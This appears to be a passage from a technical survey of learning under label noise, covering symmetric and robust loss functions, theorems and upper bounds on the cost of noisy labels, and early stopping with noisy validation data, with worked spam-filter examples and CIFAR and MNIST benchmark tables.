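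The slope of the score is fixed in this example, but letting it vary does not help in general. Manwani and Sastry let the slope vary as well for the hinge loss, which support vector machines use. The minimiser on the same noisy labels is t = (x − 8)/3, which again flags the ten-word messages. Its noisy hinge risk is 0.822, while any filter that classifies all three kinds correctly has a risk of at least 0.84. These are population risks, so more data would not change the outcome.

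Long and Servedio had proved a much more general result in 2010. It covers convex potentials, which are convex losses that depend only on the product of the score and the label (±1), slope downwards where that product is zero, and approach zero as it grows. For any convex potential and any nonzero rate of symmetric noise, there is a separable dataset on which the linear classifier that minimises the loss on the noisy labels does no better than guessing. Their construction also combines a point far from the boundary, which incurs a large loss when mislabelled, with a large group of points near the boundary that end up on the wrong side.

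Non-convex losses can also fail under label noise. In *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) tested two of them, TangentBoost and t-logistic, on a version of Long and Servedio's dataset with 30 per cent noise. They searched a fine grid of linear rules for the minimiser of each loss, and both minimisers misclassified half the data.

### Why the hypothesis class matters

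The failure disappears if the filter can give each kind of message its own score. A legitimate message then has an expected exponential loss of 0.7e^t + 0.3e^(−t), which is lowest at t = −0.42. For spam, the best score is +0.42. All three decisions are right, and the noise has only moved the scores closer to zero.

No filter of the form x + b can give five-word and ten-word messages the same score. The class contains a perfect classifier, but it lacks the scores that minimise the noisy exponential risk, and the filter in the class with the lowest such risk gives ten-word messages a score with the wrong sign. With the 0-1 loss, it was enough for the class to contain the right decisions.

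Cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks, behaves in the same way. If a network outputs u as the probability of spam at input x, its expected loss on the recorded labels is

−p̃(x) ln u − (1 − p̃(x)) ln(1 − u),

which is lowest at u = p̃(x). With unlimited data and no restriction on the class, the network therefore recovers the probabilities of the recorded labels exactly. The same holds for any number of classes. Under class-preserving noise, the network's top prediction is still right, even though its probabilities are not. For symmetric uniform noise, van Rooyen and colleagues prove that every classification-calibrated loss is tolerant when the class contains all functions.

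Classes used in practice never contain all measurable functions. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) stresses that the standard theorems connecting surrogate and 0-1 risk assume a class that does, so they do not cover a restricted class even when every label is correct. Enlarging the class brings it closer to meeting that assumption but requires more data.

Least squares is an exception among the convex losses. For a linear rule with weights w, it minimises the average of (w·x − y)², with y = ±1, and the solution is w = E[xxᵀ]⁻¹E[xy]. Symmetric uniform noise does not change the inputs and multiplies E[xy] by 1 − 2ρ. All the weights shrink by that factor, so every score keeps its sign. Linear discriminant analysis, which failed in the simulation by Cannings and colleagues, is closely related to least squares. Noise preserves the direction of its boundary too, but the method sets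 the boundary's position from the recorded class sizes and averages, which the noise changes.

The exception does not extend to non-uniform noise. Manwani and Sastry placed 36 points on a circle so that a line through the centre separated the classes, and gave 12 of them a label error rate of 0.4. Least squares misclassified four points. Minimising the 0-1 loss would have misclassified none, because a line could separate the classes perfectly and every error rate was below one half.

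### Symmetric losses

Ghosh and colleagues found a property of the loss that makes the hypothesis class irrelevant. Write L(t, +) and L(t, −) for the loss of a score t under each label. The loss is symmetric if

L(t, +) + L(t, −) = K

for every score t, where K is a constant. Flipping a label then turns a loss of L into K − L. Under symmetric uniform noise the noisy risk of any classifier f is therefore

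R̃(f) = (1 − ρ)R(f) + ρ(K − R(f)) = (1 − 2ρ)R(f) + ρK,

where both risks use the loss L. If ρ is below one half, this line slopes upwards, so the classifier with the lowest noisy risk also has the lowest clean risk. The proof uses nothing about the data or the class. With K = 1 it is the identity for the 0-1 loss from the second section.

The table tests the common losses. In each case L(t, −) is the same function with the sign of t reversed.

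| Loss | L(t, +) | L(t, +) + L(t, −) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | e^(−t) | e^t + e^(−t) |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^(−t)) | 1.39 at t = 0, then grows |
| Squared | (1 − t)² | 2 + 2t² |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − t) | 2 if t is between −1 and 1, otherwise 1 + \|t\| |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^(βt)) | 1 |
| Ramp | 1 − βt, cut off at 0 and 2 | 2 |
| Unhinged | 1 − t | 2 |

The sigmoid and ramp losses are continuous versions of the 0-1 loss, with a parameter β that sets how steeply they fall near t = 0. Both limit the loss from a wrong label, however extreme the score. In the three-message example, minimising the sigmoid loss with β = 1 gives a threshold of about 10.53 words on both clean and noisy labels, and the filter makes no errors.

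A loss can be noise-tolerant for a particular class of classifiers without being symmetric, as least squares is. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that a loss must be symmetric to meet a stronger condition, that noise never changes which of two joint distributions of scores and labels has the lower risk.

The theorem preserves the minimiser of the surrogate risk, which may be a poor classifier. In the three-message example, the unhinged loss has a clean risk of (7 + b)/3, which keeps falling as b decreases. If the designers restrict b to at least −20, training sets b to −20 on both clean and noisy labels. The filter then flags nothing and is wrong on a third of the mail, even though the loss is perfectly tolerant of the noise.

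### The only convex symmetric loss

The unhinged loss is the hinge loss without the cut-off at zero. Up to scale and added constants, it is the only convex loss that is symmetric, meaning that L(t, +) and L(t, −) sum to a constant. If both are convex, then L(t, +) equals a constant minus a convex function, so it is also concave and must be a straight line. This uniqueness result is about symmetry, so it does not contradict the fact that least squares tolerates label noise for linear rules.

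Long and Servedio's theorem does not apply to the unhinged loss, because this loss has no lower bound. A convex potential can never fall below zero, so a correct label on an easy message barely lowers the loss, while a wrong one may raise it a great deal. As the score moves further from zero, the unhinged loss falls under the correct label as fast as it rises under the wrong one. A five-word message with a score of −5.5 has a loss of −4.5 under its correct label and 6.5 under the wrong one. At a noise rate of 30 per cent the average is −1.2, so minimising the average loss still favours the score the message had on clean labels.

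The missing lower bound also means the risk has no minimum unless something limits the size of the scores. Van Rooyen and colleagues add a penalty on the squared length of w. The solution is then proportional to E[yx]. If the classes are equally common, this vector points from the average legitimate message to the average spam message. Noise multiplies this vector by 1 − 2ρ, which doesn't change any decisions.

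They also show that a support vector machine with a strong enough penalty of this kind gives the same solution, because its scores stay between −1 and 1, where the hinge and unhinged losses are identical. Other twice-differentiable convex potentials approach this solution as the penalty grows, because every smooth curve is nearly straight close to zero. So heavy regularisation can protect ordinary convex losses from label noise, but it limits them to a rule that compares averages.

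How much that limit affects accuracy depends on the data. On images of handwritten zeros and sevens with 40 per cent noise, the unhinged loss had an average error rate of 2 per cent and the hinge loss 39 per cent. On a dataset of DNA sequences, the unhinged loss had an error rate of 19 per cent both with clean labels and with 30 per cent noise. The hinge loss, which lacks the guarantee, did better there when few labels were wrong. Its error rate was 5 per cent with clean labels and 15 per cent with 10 per cent noise, and it did worse than the unhinged loss only once noise reached 20 per cent.

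### Steep slopes for non-uniform noise

When the error rate varies with the input, the noisy risk under a symmetric loss becomes

R̃(f) = K E[ρ(x)] + E[(1 − 2ρ(x)) L(f(x), y)].

Under the sigmoid loss, as under the 0-1 loss, noise reduces the weight of some inputs. A perfect classifier has zero risk under the 0-1 loss, so no other classifier can have lower risk, whatever the positive weights. The sigmoid loss is never zero, even for a correct decision, so training can reduce the weighted risk by increasing the margin of one correct decision at the expense of another.

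Suppose that in the three-message example only the ten-word messages are mislabelled, at a rate of 0.45, so their weight is 0.1. With β = 1, a threshold near 10.5 gives the eleven-word spam a score of about 0.5 and a loss of almost 0.4. Lowering the threshold reduces that loss, and the resulting errors on ten-word messages have only a tenth of their full weight. The minimiser therefore has a threshold of about 8.1 and misclassifies the ten-word messages. With β = 5, correct decisions near the boundary already have a small loss, so moving the threshold reduces the loss less. The threshold settles at about 10.2, which classifies the messages correctly.

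Ghosh and colleagues prove that the sigmoid and ramp losses tolerate non-uniform noise if the slope β is large enough, every error rate is below one half, and some classifier in the class makes no errors on clean labels (zero Bayes risk). Without the last condition, increasing β does not guarantee noise tolerance, because the loss approaches the 0-1 loss, which can itself select the wrong classifier. Their proof finds a sufficient slope for each competing classifier separately, so an infinite class would need a further argument that one slope suffices for all. They suggest choosing β by cross-validation. A very steep sigmoid is nearly flat everywhere except at the boundary, so it has the same vanishing gradients that made the 0-1 loss impractical.

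### Many classes and mean absolute error

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, extended the theorem to c classes. A loss is symmetric if its values over all c possible labels always add up to the same constant C. With errors spread evenly over the wrong labels,

R̃(f) = (1 − cρ/(c − 1))R(f) + Cρ/(c − 1),

so the minimiser survives any rate below (c − 1)/c.

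A neural network usually ends in a softmax layer, which turns the raw class scores into probabilities u that add up to one. If the recorded label is y, cross-entropy is −ln u_y. Mean absolute error is the sum of the absolute differences between these probabilities and a vector with 1 for the recorded class and 0 elsewhere, which equals 2 − 2u_y. Summed over all c possible labels, this is always 2c − 2, so mean absolute error is symmetric. Cross-entropy is not symmetric, and a single label can make it arbitrarily large if the network gives that label almost no probability.

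Expected cross-entropy is lowest when the network outputs the label probabilities, while expected mean absolute error is lowest when it puts all its probability on the most likely label. An appendix to the 2017 paper mistakenly treats the label probabilities as the minimiser for mean absolute error too, but its conclusion that this loss leads an unrestricted network to the right class still holds.

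In those early experiments the difference under noise was large. With 60 per cent symmetric noise on MNIST, the set of handwritten digits, networks trained with cross-entropy were 59 per cent accurate on clean test images and those trained with mean absolute error 98 per cent. Harder datasets exposed a weakness, which the gradients explain. The derivative of each loss with respect to the raw score of the recorded class is

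cross-entropy: −(1 − u_y)

mean absolute error: −2u_y(1 − u_y).

The gradient of mean absolute error is the gradient of cross-entropy multiplied by 2u_y, where u_y is the probability the network gives to the labelled class. An untrained network with 100 classes gives each a probability of about 0.01, so the gradient of mean absolute error starts about 50 times smaller than that of cross-entropy. With 1,000 classes it starts about 500 times smaller. Larger training steps only partly fix this, because with 100 classes the gradient grows about 25-fold by the time u_y reaches one half.

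The factor 2u_y also makes training resistant to label noise. If a network has learned to recognise trousers, an image of trousers labelled "shirt" has a low u_y and hardly affects the weights. But a correctly labelled image that the network has not yet learned to recognise also has a low u_y, so it hardly affects the weights either.

In *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026) trained on clean labels from CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Mean absolute error reached an accuracy of only 16.7 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent for cross-entropy. Training with mean absolute error can also fail erratically. In *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem* (2026), it reached 78.5 per cent on a set of medical images with clean labels, fell to 48.8 per cent when 10 per cent of the labels were wrong, and partly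 recovered at higher noise rates. If the cause were lost information in the labels, the results would not improve as noise increased, so the problem is probably in the optimisation.

### Attempts to fit well and stay robust

Zhang and Sabuncu proposed generalised cross-entropy in 2018 as a compromise between the two losses. It is

(1 − u_y^q) / q,

where q lies between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0 it becomes cross-entropy, and at q = 1 it is half the mean absolute error. Its gradient is that of cross-entropy multiplied by u_y^q. At u_y = 0.01 and q = 0.5 the factor is 0.1, compared with 0.02 for mean absolute error. The loss is not symmetric for q below 1, so the designer gives up part of the guarantee in exchange for faster learning. Symmetric cross-entropy, despite its name, makes a similar trade by adding a multiple of mean absolute error to ordinary cross-entropy. *Joint Asymmetric Loss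 for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes such mixtures as choosing a gradient somewhere between those of their two parents.

In 2020 Ma and colleagues showed how to make any loss symmetric by dividing it by the sum of its values over all labels, so that the normalised values always add up to one. The normalised losses fitted poorly, so Ma and colleagues combined an "active" loss, which raises the probability of the recorded class, with a "passive" one, which also explicitly lowers the probabilities of the other classes. The sum of the two is symmetric if both losses are.

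Asymmetric losses, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2021, relax the symmetry condition. If each label i has a weight w_i and label t has the largest, a loss is asymmetric when the weighted sum of its values over all labels is lowest with all the network's probability on t. Mean absolute error is asymmetric in this sense, but cross-entropy is not, because its weighted sum is lowest when the probabilities are proportional to the weights. On separable data with class-preserving noise, the true label has the largest weight at every input, so an asymmetric loss is lowest at each input when the network puts all its probability on the true label.

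The guarantee for asymmetric losses is weaker than the theorem on symmetric losses, which holds for every model class. The guarantee applies to each input separately, so it needs a class flexible enough to reach the best output at every input. In a class that flexible, minimising cross-entropy also gives the right top label, so any accuracy advantage of asymmetric losses must come from how networks learn from finite samples.

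*Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no symmetry condition with a variation ratio for each loss, which equals 1 when the loss is symmetric. It proves bounds on excess risk that tighten as the ratio falls.

### The losses of 2026

Lemire Paquin and colleagues make a loss symmetric by subtraction instead of division. From the loss for the recorded label they subtract its average over all labels, and the remainder always sums to zero. Applied to cross-entropy, this gives

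−z_y + (z_1 + … + z_c)/c,

which is the unhinged loss for c classes. They prove that it is the only convex symmetric loss, up to scale and constants, among those that treat all classes alike and never increase as the score of the recorded class rises. They then mix it with mean absolute error in a loss called α-MAE. The unhinged part keeps a strong gradient where that of mean absolute error vanishes, and the mixture is still symmetric. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 labels rises from 16.7 per cent for mean absolute error alone to 74.0.

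Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, build their losses from a function h of a single probability. One part, target separation, is

h(u_y) − a × (the sum of h(u_i) over the other classes).

If a = 1/(c − 1), the result is symmetric for any h and equals the loss from the subtraction method of Lemire Paquin and colleagues, multiplied by c/(c − 1). Other values of a can give an asymmetric loss, depending on how much the slope of h varies.

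The other part, binary reduction, compares the recorded class with each of the others, using the ratio u_y/(u_y + u_i), and averages a two-class loss over these comparisons. Hu and Ma suspect that when a network starts to memorise a wrong label, it also raises the probabilities of unrelated classes. If u_y is small, even a slight rise in u_i changes the ratio considerably, so the loss discourages such rises. They choose the slope of the base function first, then integrate it to get the loss. An exponential slope gives the loss BEF, and a quadratic slope gives BQF. Both combine the two parts, and in tests on human labelling errors the combination did better than either part alone.

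The table shows their results on CIFAR-100 as percentage accuracy on clean test images, averaged over three runs. The asymmetric noise follows a fixed pattern of confusions between classes. The instance-dependent noise comes from a program that generates wrong labels based on the image, and the human errors come from CIFAR-100N.

| Loss | Clean | Symmetric 40% | Symmetric 80% | Asymmetric 40% | Instance-dependent 60% | Human errors |
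|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.4 | 40.0 | 7.8 | 41.8 | 24.7 | 49.7 |
| Generalised cross-entropy (2018) | 64.6 | 57.5 | 20.8 | 41.9 | 41.8 | 51.6 |
| Normalised cross-entropy (2020) | 29.5 | 19.4 | 8.6 | 20.5 | 14.3 | 22.8 |
| Active and passive pair (2020) | 68.0 | 58.1 | 25.6 | 42.1 | 41.3 | 55.1 |
| Joint asymmetric loss (2025) | 70.7 | 64.4 | 22.9 | 56.7 | 51.7 | 59.3 |
| BQF (2026) | 71.5 | 64.6 | 29.8 | 60.3 | 53.5 | 59.8 |

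The new loss does not sacrifice accuracy on clean labels, which was the main objection to mean absolute error. It improves most on the 2025 loss under severe symmetric noise and asymmetric noise. The two differ by half a point on human errors. Normalised cross-entropy satisfies the symmetry condition exactly but comes last in almost every column, so the theorem alone is a poor predictor of a network's performance.

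The gains are smaller on larger collections of real data. On Clothing1M, the million clothing images from the previous section, BEF reached 70.0 per cent, compared with 69.9 for the best earlier loss and 68.0 for cross-entropy. On the first 50 classes of WebVision, a set of web images, BEF reached 72.2 per cent, compared with 70.3 for the best earlier loss and 65.5 for cross-entropy. Using only 50 classes avoids the setting where robust losses have struggled most. According to *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise* (2026), Staats and colleagues found that robust losses which worked on the CIFAR datasets largely failed to learn on all 1,000 classes of WebVision. They traced the failure to the outputs of untrained networks, which lie where the gradients vanish, and reduced the problem by adding to the raw scores a constant that depends only on the number of classes.

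Differences of a point or two between losses may be due as much to the training recipe as to the losses themselves. Lemire Paquin and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 with 40 per cent asymmetric noise, using two schedules for reducing the step size. The unhinged loss reached 42.6 per cent accuracy under the first schedule and 64.8 under the second. Under the first schedule, switching losses made less difference than that, except when switching away from mean absolute error. Hu and Ma gained 3.3 points on CIFAR-10 with 40 per cent asymmetric noise by tuning BEF to that setting, while the untuned version was only one point ahead of the best earlier loss. Results also can't be compared between the two papers, since plain cross-entropy scores 19.2 per cent in one and 32.6 in the other on CIFAR-10 with 80 per cent symmetric noise.

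### Tolerance in the population and memorisation

The theorem on symmetric losses compares expected losses over the whole population, where each input appears with its wrong labels in their true proportions. But a training set usually contains each image once, with one label, and a large enough network can fit all of these labels, including the wrong ones. Lemire Paquin and colleagues cite experiments from 2017 in which standard networks fitted completely random labels.

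If 40 per cent of the labels in a training set of 50,000 images are wrong, a perfect classifier disagrees with 20,000 of them, and its average mean absolute error on the training set is 0.8. A network that has memorised every label has an average error of zero. Its training loss is also zero, or arbitrarily close to it, under the 0-1 loss, cross-entropy, generalised cross-entropy and the sigmoid loss. Under the unhinged loss, it reaches the lowest value allowed by the limits the designers have set on the scores. Minimising the training loss completely would therefore favour memorisation under any of these losses, symmetric or not. The 2017 paper by Ghosh and colleagues extends its guarantee to finite samples, but only for classes of classifiers whose VC dimension is small compared with the number of examples, which rules out a network that can fit every labelling.

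Robust losses help large networks because training stops well short of that minimum. Under cross-entropy, a wrong label to which the network assigns low probability produces almost the largest possible gradient, and the network soon starts to fit it. Under mean absolute error, the same label produces almost no gradient. Losses between these two delay memorisation to different degrees, but it can still happen if training continues. Hu and Ma plotted test accuracy during training on CIFAR-100 for generalised cross-entropy and for a pair of normalised and asymmetric losses. Accuracy rose quickly for both, then levelled off or declined under several kinds of noise as the networks began to fit the wrong labels. The performance of such a loss therefore depends partly on when training ends, which designers often have to choose using noisy held-out labels.

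## Upper bounds on what noisy labels can cost

The conditions in the earlier sections under which noise is harmless often fail on real data. A designer who has chosen a spam filter by its noisy risk then needs to know how much less accurate it may be than the filter with the lowest clean risk. Three upper bounds, each under different assumptions, limit the excess clean risk R(f̃\*) − r. Here R is the clean risk, f̃\* is the noisy minimiser, f\* is the clean minimiser in the same hypothesis class, and r = R(f\*).

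### A bound from the highest noise rate

The first bound, from Ghosh and colleagues, builds on the weighted form of the noisy risk, which multiplies the loss at input x by 1 − 2ρ(x). It assumes two classes, a nonnegative symmetric loss, and noise rates no higher than some ρ_max < 1/2. The rates may depend on the class as well as the input, and the classes may overlap.

1. f̃\* has the lowest noisy risk, so its weighted clean risk is no higher than that of f\*.
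2. No weight is above 1, so the weighted clean risk of f\* is at most r.
3. No weight is below 1 − 2ρ_max, so the weighted clean risk of f̃\* is at least (1 − 2ρ_max)R(f̃\*).

Together these give

R(f̃\*) ≤ r / (1 − 2ρ_max).

When the maximum noise rate is 40 per cent, the chosen filter's error rate is at most 5r, where r is the best filter's error rate. So if the best filter is wrong on 2 per cent of messages, the chosen one is wrong on at most 10 per cent. If r is zero, the chosen filter makes no errors either, which is the earlier theorem about perfect classifiers.

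The factor of five is attainable. Suppose the best filter errs on 10 per cent of messages, all of a kind that users always label correctly, and another filter errs on 50 per cent, all of a kind that users mislabel 40 per cent of the time. The first filter's errors add 0.10 to its noisy risk and the second's add 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so the two filters tie on noisy labels.

The bound is loose for milder patterns of noise. If every label has the same 40 per cent chance of being wrong, the noise adds no risk, but the bound still allows 5r. Using the lowest rate ρ_min in the second step fixes this, because it changes the factor to (1 − 2ρ_min)/(1 − 2ρ_max), which is 1 when the rate is constant.

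In 2017 Ghosh and colleagues extended the bound to c classes, for noise that spreads errors evenly over the wrong labels:

R(f̃\*) ≤ r / (1 − cρ_max/(c − 1)).

With ten classes and a maximum noise rate of 40 per cent, the bound is only 1.8r. It may be loose when noise is heavy, but it holds for every distribution of the data.

Both versions concern the risk under the loss that training minimises. For the 0-1 loss, this risk is the error rate, but the sigmoid loss is positive even for correct decisions. In the three-message example of the last section, the best filter makes no errors but still has a sigmoid risk of 0.25. At a maximum noise rate of 45 per cent, the bound on the sigmoid risk is 2.5. The sigmoid loss never exceeds 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but rules nothing out.

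The bound also assumes that the learner finds the classifier with the lowest true noisy risk. If training on a finite sample produces a classifier whose noisy risk exceeds that minimum by ε, the same proof gives a bound of (r + ε)/(1 − 2ρ_max). When ρ_max is 40 per cent, each percentage point of excess noisy risk can therefore add five percentage points to the bound.

In the two-region example, f₁ has a clean risk of 0.20, f₂ has the lower noisy risk, and the highest noise rate is 0.45. The bound on the clean risk of f₂ is 0.20/0.1 = 2, which is vacuous. Including the lowest noise rate, 0.05, lowers the bound only to 1.8.

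A single region with very noisy labels is enough to make the bound vacuous. A designer can set that region aside and assume that the chosen classifier gets all of it wrong. If the region holds a share s of the inputs and noise rates elsewhere are at most ρ′, the error rate is at most s + r/(1 − 2ρ′). For f₂ this gives 0.6 + 0.20/0.9, or about 0.82. This bound is no longer vacuous, though it is still about twice the true error rate of 0.40.

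### A bound from the covariance

The second bound rests on the covariance identity for noise that is symmetric at each input. It applies to the 0-1 loss, needs no separability, and requires only that the mean noise rate ρ be below (c − 1)/c, so the rate at some inputs may be higher. Since f̃\* has a noisy risk no higher than that of f\*, writing out both risks with the identity and rearranging gives

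R(f̃\*) − R(f\*) ≤ [Cov(f\*) − Cov(f̃\*)] / ((c − 1)/c − ρ),

where Cov(f) is the covariance between the noise rate and the chance that f is right.

In the two-region example the covariances are 0.048 for f₁ and −0.064 for f₂, and the mean noise rate is 0.29. The extra risk is therefore at most 0.112/0.21 = 0.53, while its true value is 0.20. The bound is loose because the proof uses only that f₂ has the lower noisy risk, not that it is lower by 0.14.

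Computing these covariances requires knowing where each classifier is right, so Toner and Storkey bound them using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations. The noise rate has a standard deviation of 0.196, and the indicator of whether a classifier is right has one of 0.40 for f₁ and 0.49 for f₂. The extra risk is therefore at most (0.40 + 0.49) × 0.196/0.21 = 0.83. Adding f₁'s risk of 0.20 gives a bound of 1.03, which is vacuous too because risk cannot exceed 1.

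| Bound | What the designer must know besides r | Limit on the clean risk of f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rate | ρ_max | 2.00 |
| Highest and lowest rates | ρ_max and ρ_min | 1.80 |
| Noisiest region set aside | Its size, and the highest rate elsewhere | 0.82 |
| Covariance | Where the noise is and where each classifier errs | 0.73 |
| Covariance with Cauchy–Schwarz | Mean and spread of the rates, accuracy of each classifier | 1.03 |
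| True clean risk | | 0.40 |

The standard deviation of a quantity between 0 and 1 is at most one half, so a designer who knows only the noise rates can bound the extra risk by the standard deviation of those rates divided by (c − 1)/c − ρ. Here the bound is 0.93. It shrinks to zero as the noise becomes uniform, regardless of how bad the best classifier is. The bound based on the highest noise rate shrinks to zero as the best classifier becomes perfect, even if the noise is very uneven.

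### A bound for asymmetric uniform noise

Toner and Storkey derive the third bound for uniform noise that favours some wrong labels over others. They assume separable data and a transition matrix whose columns, one for each true class, are permutations of one another. Every class then has the same error rate ρ. Let ρ_hi and ρ_lo be the highest and lowest probabilities of any particular wrong label. The correct label must be the most probable, so 1 − ρ > ρ_hi.

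A correct prediction disagrees with the recorded label with probability ρ. A wrong one disagrees with a probability between 1 − ρ_hi and 1 − ρ_lo, depending on which wrong class the classifier predicts. The noisy risk of any classifier f therefore lies between two lines:

ρ + (1 − ρ − ρ_hi)R(f) ≤ R̃(f) ≤ ρ + (1 − ρ − ρ_lo)R(f).

Solving for the clean risk gives

(R̃(f) − ρ)/(1 − ρ − ρ_lo) ≤ R(f) ≤ (R̃(f) − ρ)/(1 − ρ − ρ_hi).

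Now apply the upper limit to f̃\* and the lower limit to f\*. The noisy risk of f\* is at least that of f̃\*, so

R(f̃\*) − R(f\*) ≤ (R̃(f̃\*) − ρ) × [1/(1 − ρ − ρ_hi) − 1/(1 − ρ − ρ_lo)].

A designer who knows the matrix can compute this bound, unlike the other two, from noisy labels alone. The shortfall R̃(f̃\*) − ρ is how far the best accuracy on noisy labels falls below 1 − ρ, the accuracy a perfect classifier would reach on them.

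Toner and Storkey work through two examples. The first uses the asymmetric matrix with no zero entries from the first section, where the correct label has probability 0.5 and the wrong ones 0.3 and 0.2. If the best noisy accuracy is 40 per cent, the shortfall is 0.1 and the cost is at most

0.1 × (1/0.2 − 1/0.3) = 0.167,

or 16.7 points. To reach this limit, the chosen filter would have to misfile half of all messages, always into the likelier wrong folder, and the best filter would have to misfile a third, always into the less likely one. Both would then agree with 40 per cent of the recorded labels.

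The second example has pairwise noise at 40 per cent and a best noisy accuracy of 50 per cent. One wrong label has probability 0.4 and the others zero, so the limit is 0.1 × (1/0.2 − 1/0.6) = 0.333, or 33.3 points. In general, for pairwise noise, the limit is the shortfall multiplied by

ρ / ((1 − 2ρ)(1 − ρ)).

The limits in both examples are wide because the classifiers are poor. If the shortfall were one point instead of ten, the limits would be 1.7 and 3.3 points.

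The condition on the matrix excludes much of the noise that researchers use. The standard asymmetric version of CIFAR-10, for instance, labels some trucks as cars, birds as planes, and deer as horses, and swaps some cat and dog labels, but leaves images from the other five classes correctly labelled. The proof uses only equal error rates across classes, which is a weaker requirement than the full permutation condition, but this noise fails that too.

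### Choosing when to stop training

Choosing when to stop training a network is a good test of how close real choices come to these limits. According to *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025), a noisy validation set is typically the only one available for tuning, since a clean one would require manual labelling.

Toner and Storkey injected noise into the training and validation labels of standard image collections and kept the test labels clean. They used symmetric noise on four datasets, asymmetric uniform noise on another four and non-uniform noise on two. Each network trained for a maximum of 100 to 150 epochs (passes through the data). Training stopped early if accuracy on the noisy validation set had not improved for ten epochs, and they kept the best snapshot. For comparison, they repeated this with clean validation labels. The six losses were cross-entropy, squared error,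 generalised cross-entropy, symmetric cross-entropy, and the forward and backward corrections.

Of the 60 settings, 93 per cent met the generous standard for a match described earlier. The table shows the percentage accuracy on clean test labels for the four exceptions.

| Dataset and noise | Loss | Noisy validation | Clean validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, symmetric | Backward correction | 88.5 | 89.9 |
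| Fashion-MNIST, symmetric | Squared error | 83.5 | 83.7 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | Cross-entropy | 59.5 | 63.7 |
| EMNIST, non-uniform | Generalised cross-entropy | 11.9 | 14.4 |

Three of the four exceptions occurred under symmetric uniform noise. That noise cannot have moved the minimiser, so the likely causes are the finite validation set and the rule of waiting ten epochs.

The results are similar under a stricter standard. Noisy validation lowered average accuracy by at most one point in 21 of the 24 symmetric settings, 19 of the 24 asymmetric ones and 9 of the 12 non-uniform ones. So it did almost as well without the ranking guarantee as with it. In the remaining settings the loss can be large, as in the 21-point gap on EMNIST mentioned earlier.

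Early stopping on noisy validation labels can match early stopping on clean ones and still stop at a bad time. On CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise, training to the end beat both stopping rules for all six losses. With backward correction, it reached 84.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 74.9 for noisy validation and 76.9 for clean. But noisy validation beat training to the end in 75 per cent of the 60 settings. Toner and Storkey warn that test accuracy can fall and then rise again late in training, especially when few labels are wrong, and that a rule with a short waiting period would stop training before the second rise.

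Losses are typically under a point, far below the 17 and 33 points in the worked examples, and Toner and Storkey call their bounds inadequate to explain the results. But large losses do happen. The decision trees described earlier lost 18 points when their depth was chosen by noisy accuracy.

The noise in that example meets the condition on the matrix, because it moved the same share of labels, about 42 per cent, from each of three classes to the next. At that rate, each percentage point of shortfall allows a loss of 4.5 points, so a loss of 18 points is possible only if the best tree falls at least four points short of the 58 per cent ceiling. The dataset has only 2,000 examples, so chance variation in the validation sample may account for part of the loss.

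### Why the two accuracies peak together

Toner and Storkey offer a partial explanation of why networks do so much better than the bound. It concerns which wrong classes a network predicts as training proceeds. In their example, the recorded label at every input is the true class with probability 0.6, a second class with probability 0.35 and a third with probability 0.05. Let g₂ be the share of inputs where the classifier predicts the second class and g₃ the share where it predicts the third. Then

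clean accuracy = 1 − g₂ − g₃

noisy accuracy = 0.6 − 0.25g₂ − 0.55g₃.

Wrongly predicting the second or third class lowers both clean and noisy accuracy, but each error lowers noisy accuracy more than twice as much when the prediction is the third class. A classifier that predicts the second class on 40 per cent of inputs has a noisy accuracy of 50 per cent. One that predicts the third class on 30 per cent makes fewer errors, but its noisy accuracy is only 43.5 per cent.

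Two snapshots of one network can end up in the wrong order like this only if one kind of error falls while another rises. Toner and Storkey prove that if every kind of error falls until the same epoch and rises afterwards, clean and noisy accuracy both peak at that epoch. If the low points are spread over a few epochs, both peaks lie within that span. The proof assumes separable data and class-preserving noise with the same condition on the matrix, though they show how to extend it to other uniform noise. For non-uniform noise, they also assume that the network is more accurate where labels are less noisy.

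The evidence for the pattern comes from two experiments. On three of the MNIST digits, with label probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, the two kinds of error were lowest at epochs 5 and 6. On five classes of CIFAR images, all four kinds of error were lowest at around the same time. Two experiments are weak support for a general explanation, and checking the pattern on a new dataset requires clean labels, which the designer lacks. The pattern cannot have held for the decision trees, unless sampling error alone caused their loss.

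Research on how networks memorise labels may explain why the low points coincide. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) describes two stages of training. In the first, a network learns more from the signal in a mislabelled example than from the noise in it. In the second, it learns more from the noise. All kinds of error would then fall during the first stage and rise during the second.

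Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained a small network on MNIST with 40 per cent of the training labels wrong. After five epochs, the network predicted the true class for 96 per cent of the mislabelled images. Accuracy on clean test images peaked at about epoch 5, and the network began to reproduce the wrong labels in appreciable numbers only around epoch 12.

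### How much validation data the choice needs

Baygorrea and Gomes also measured how much clean accuracy different stopping rules lose compared with the best epoch. The table gives the average loss, in percentage points, over ten runs with symmetric noise.

| Stopping rule | 20% noise | 40% noise | 60% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train for all 200 epochs | 12.0 | 30.8 | 52.0 | 66.3 |
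| 5,000 noisy validation labels | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 noisy validation labels | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 500 noisy validation labels | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Label Wave (no validation set) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

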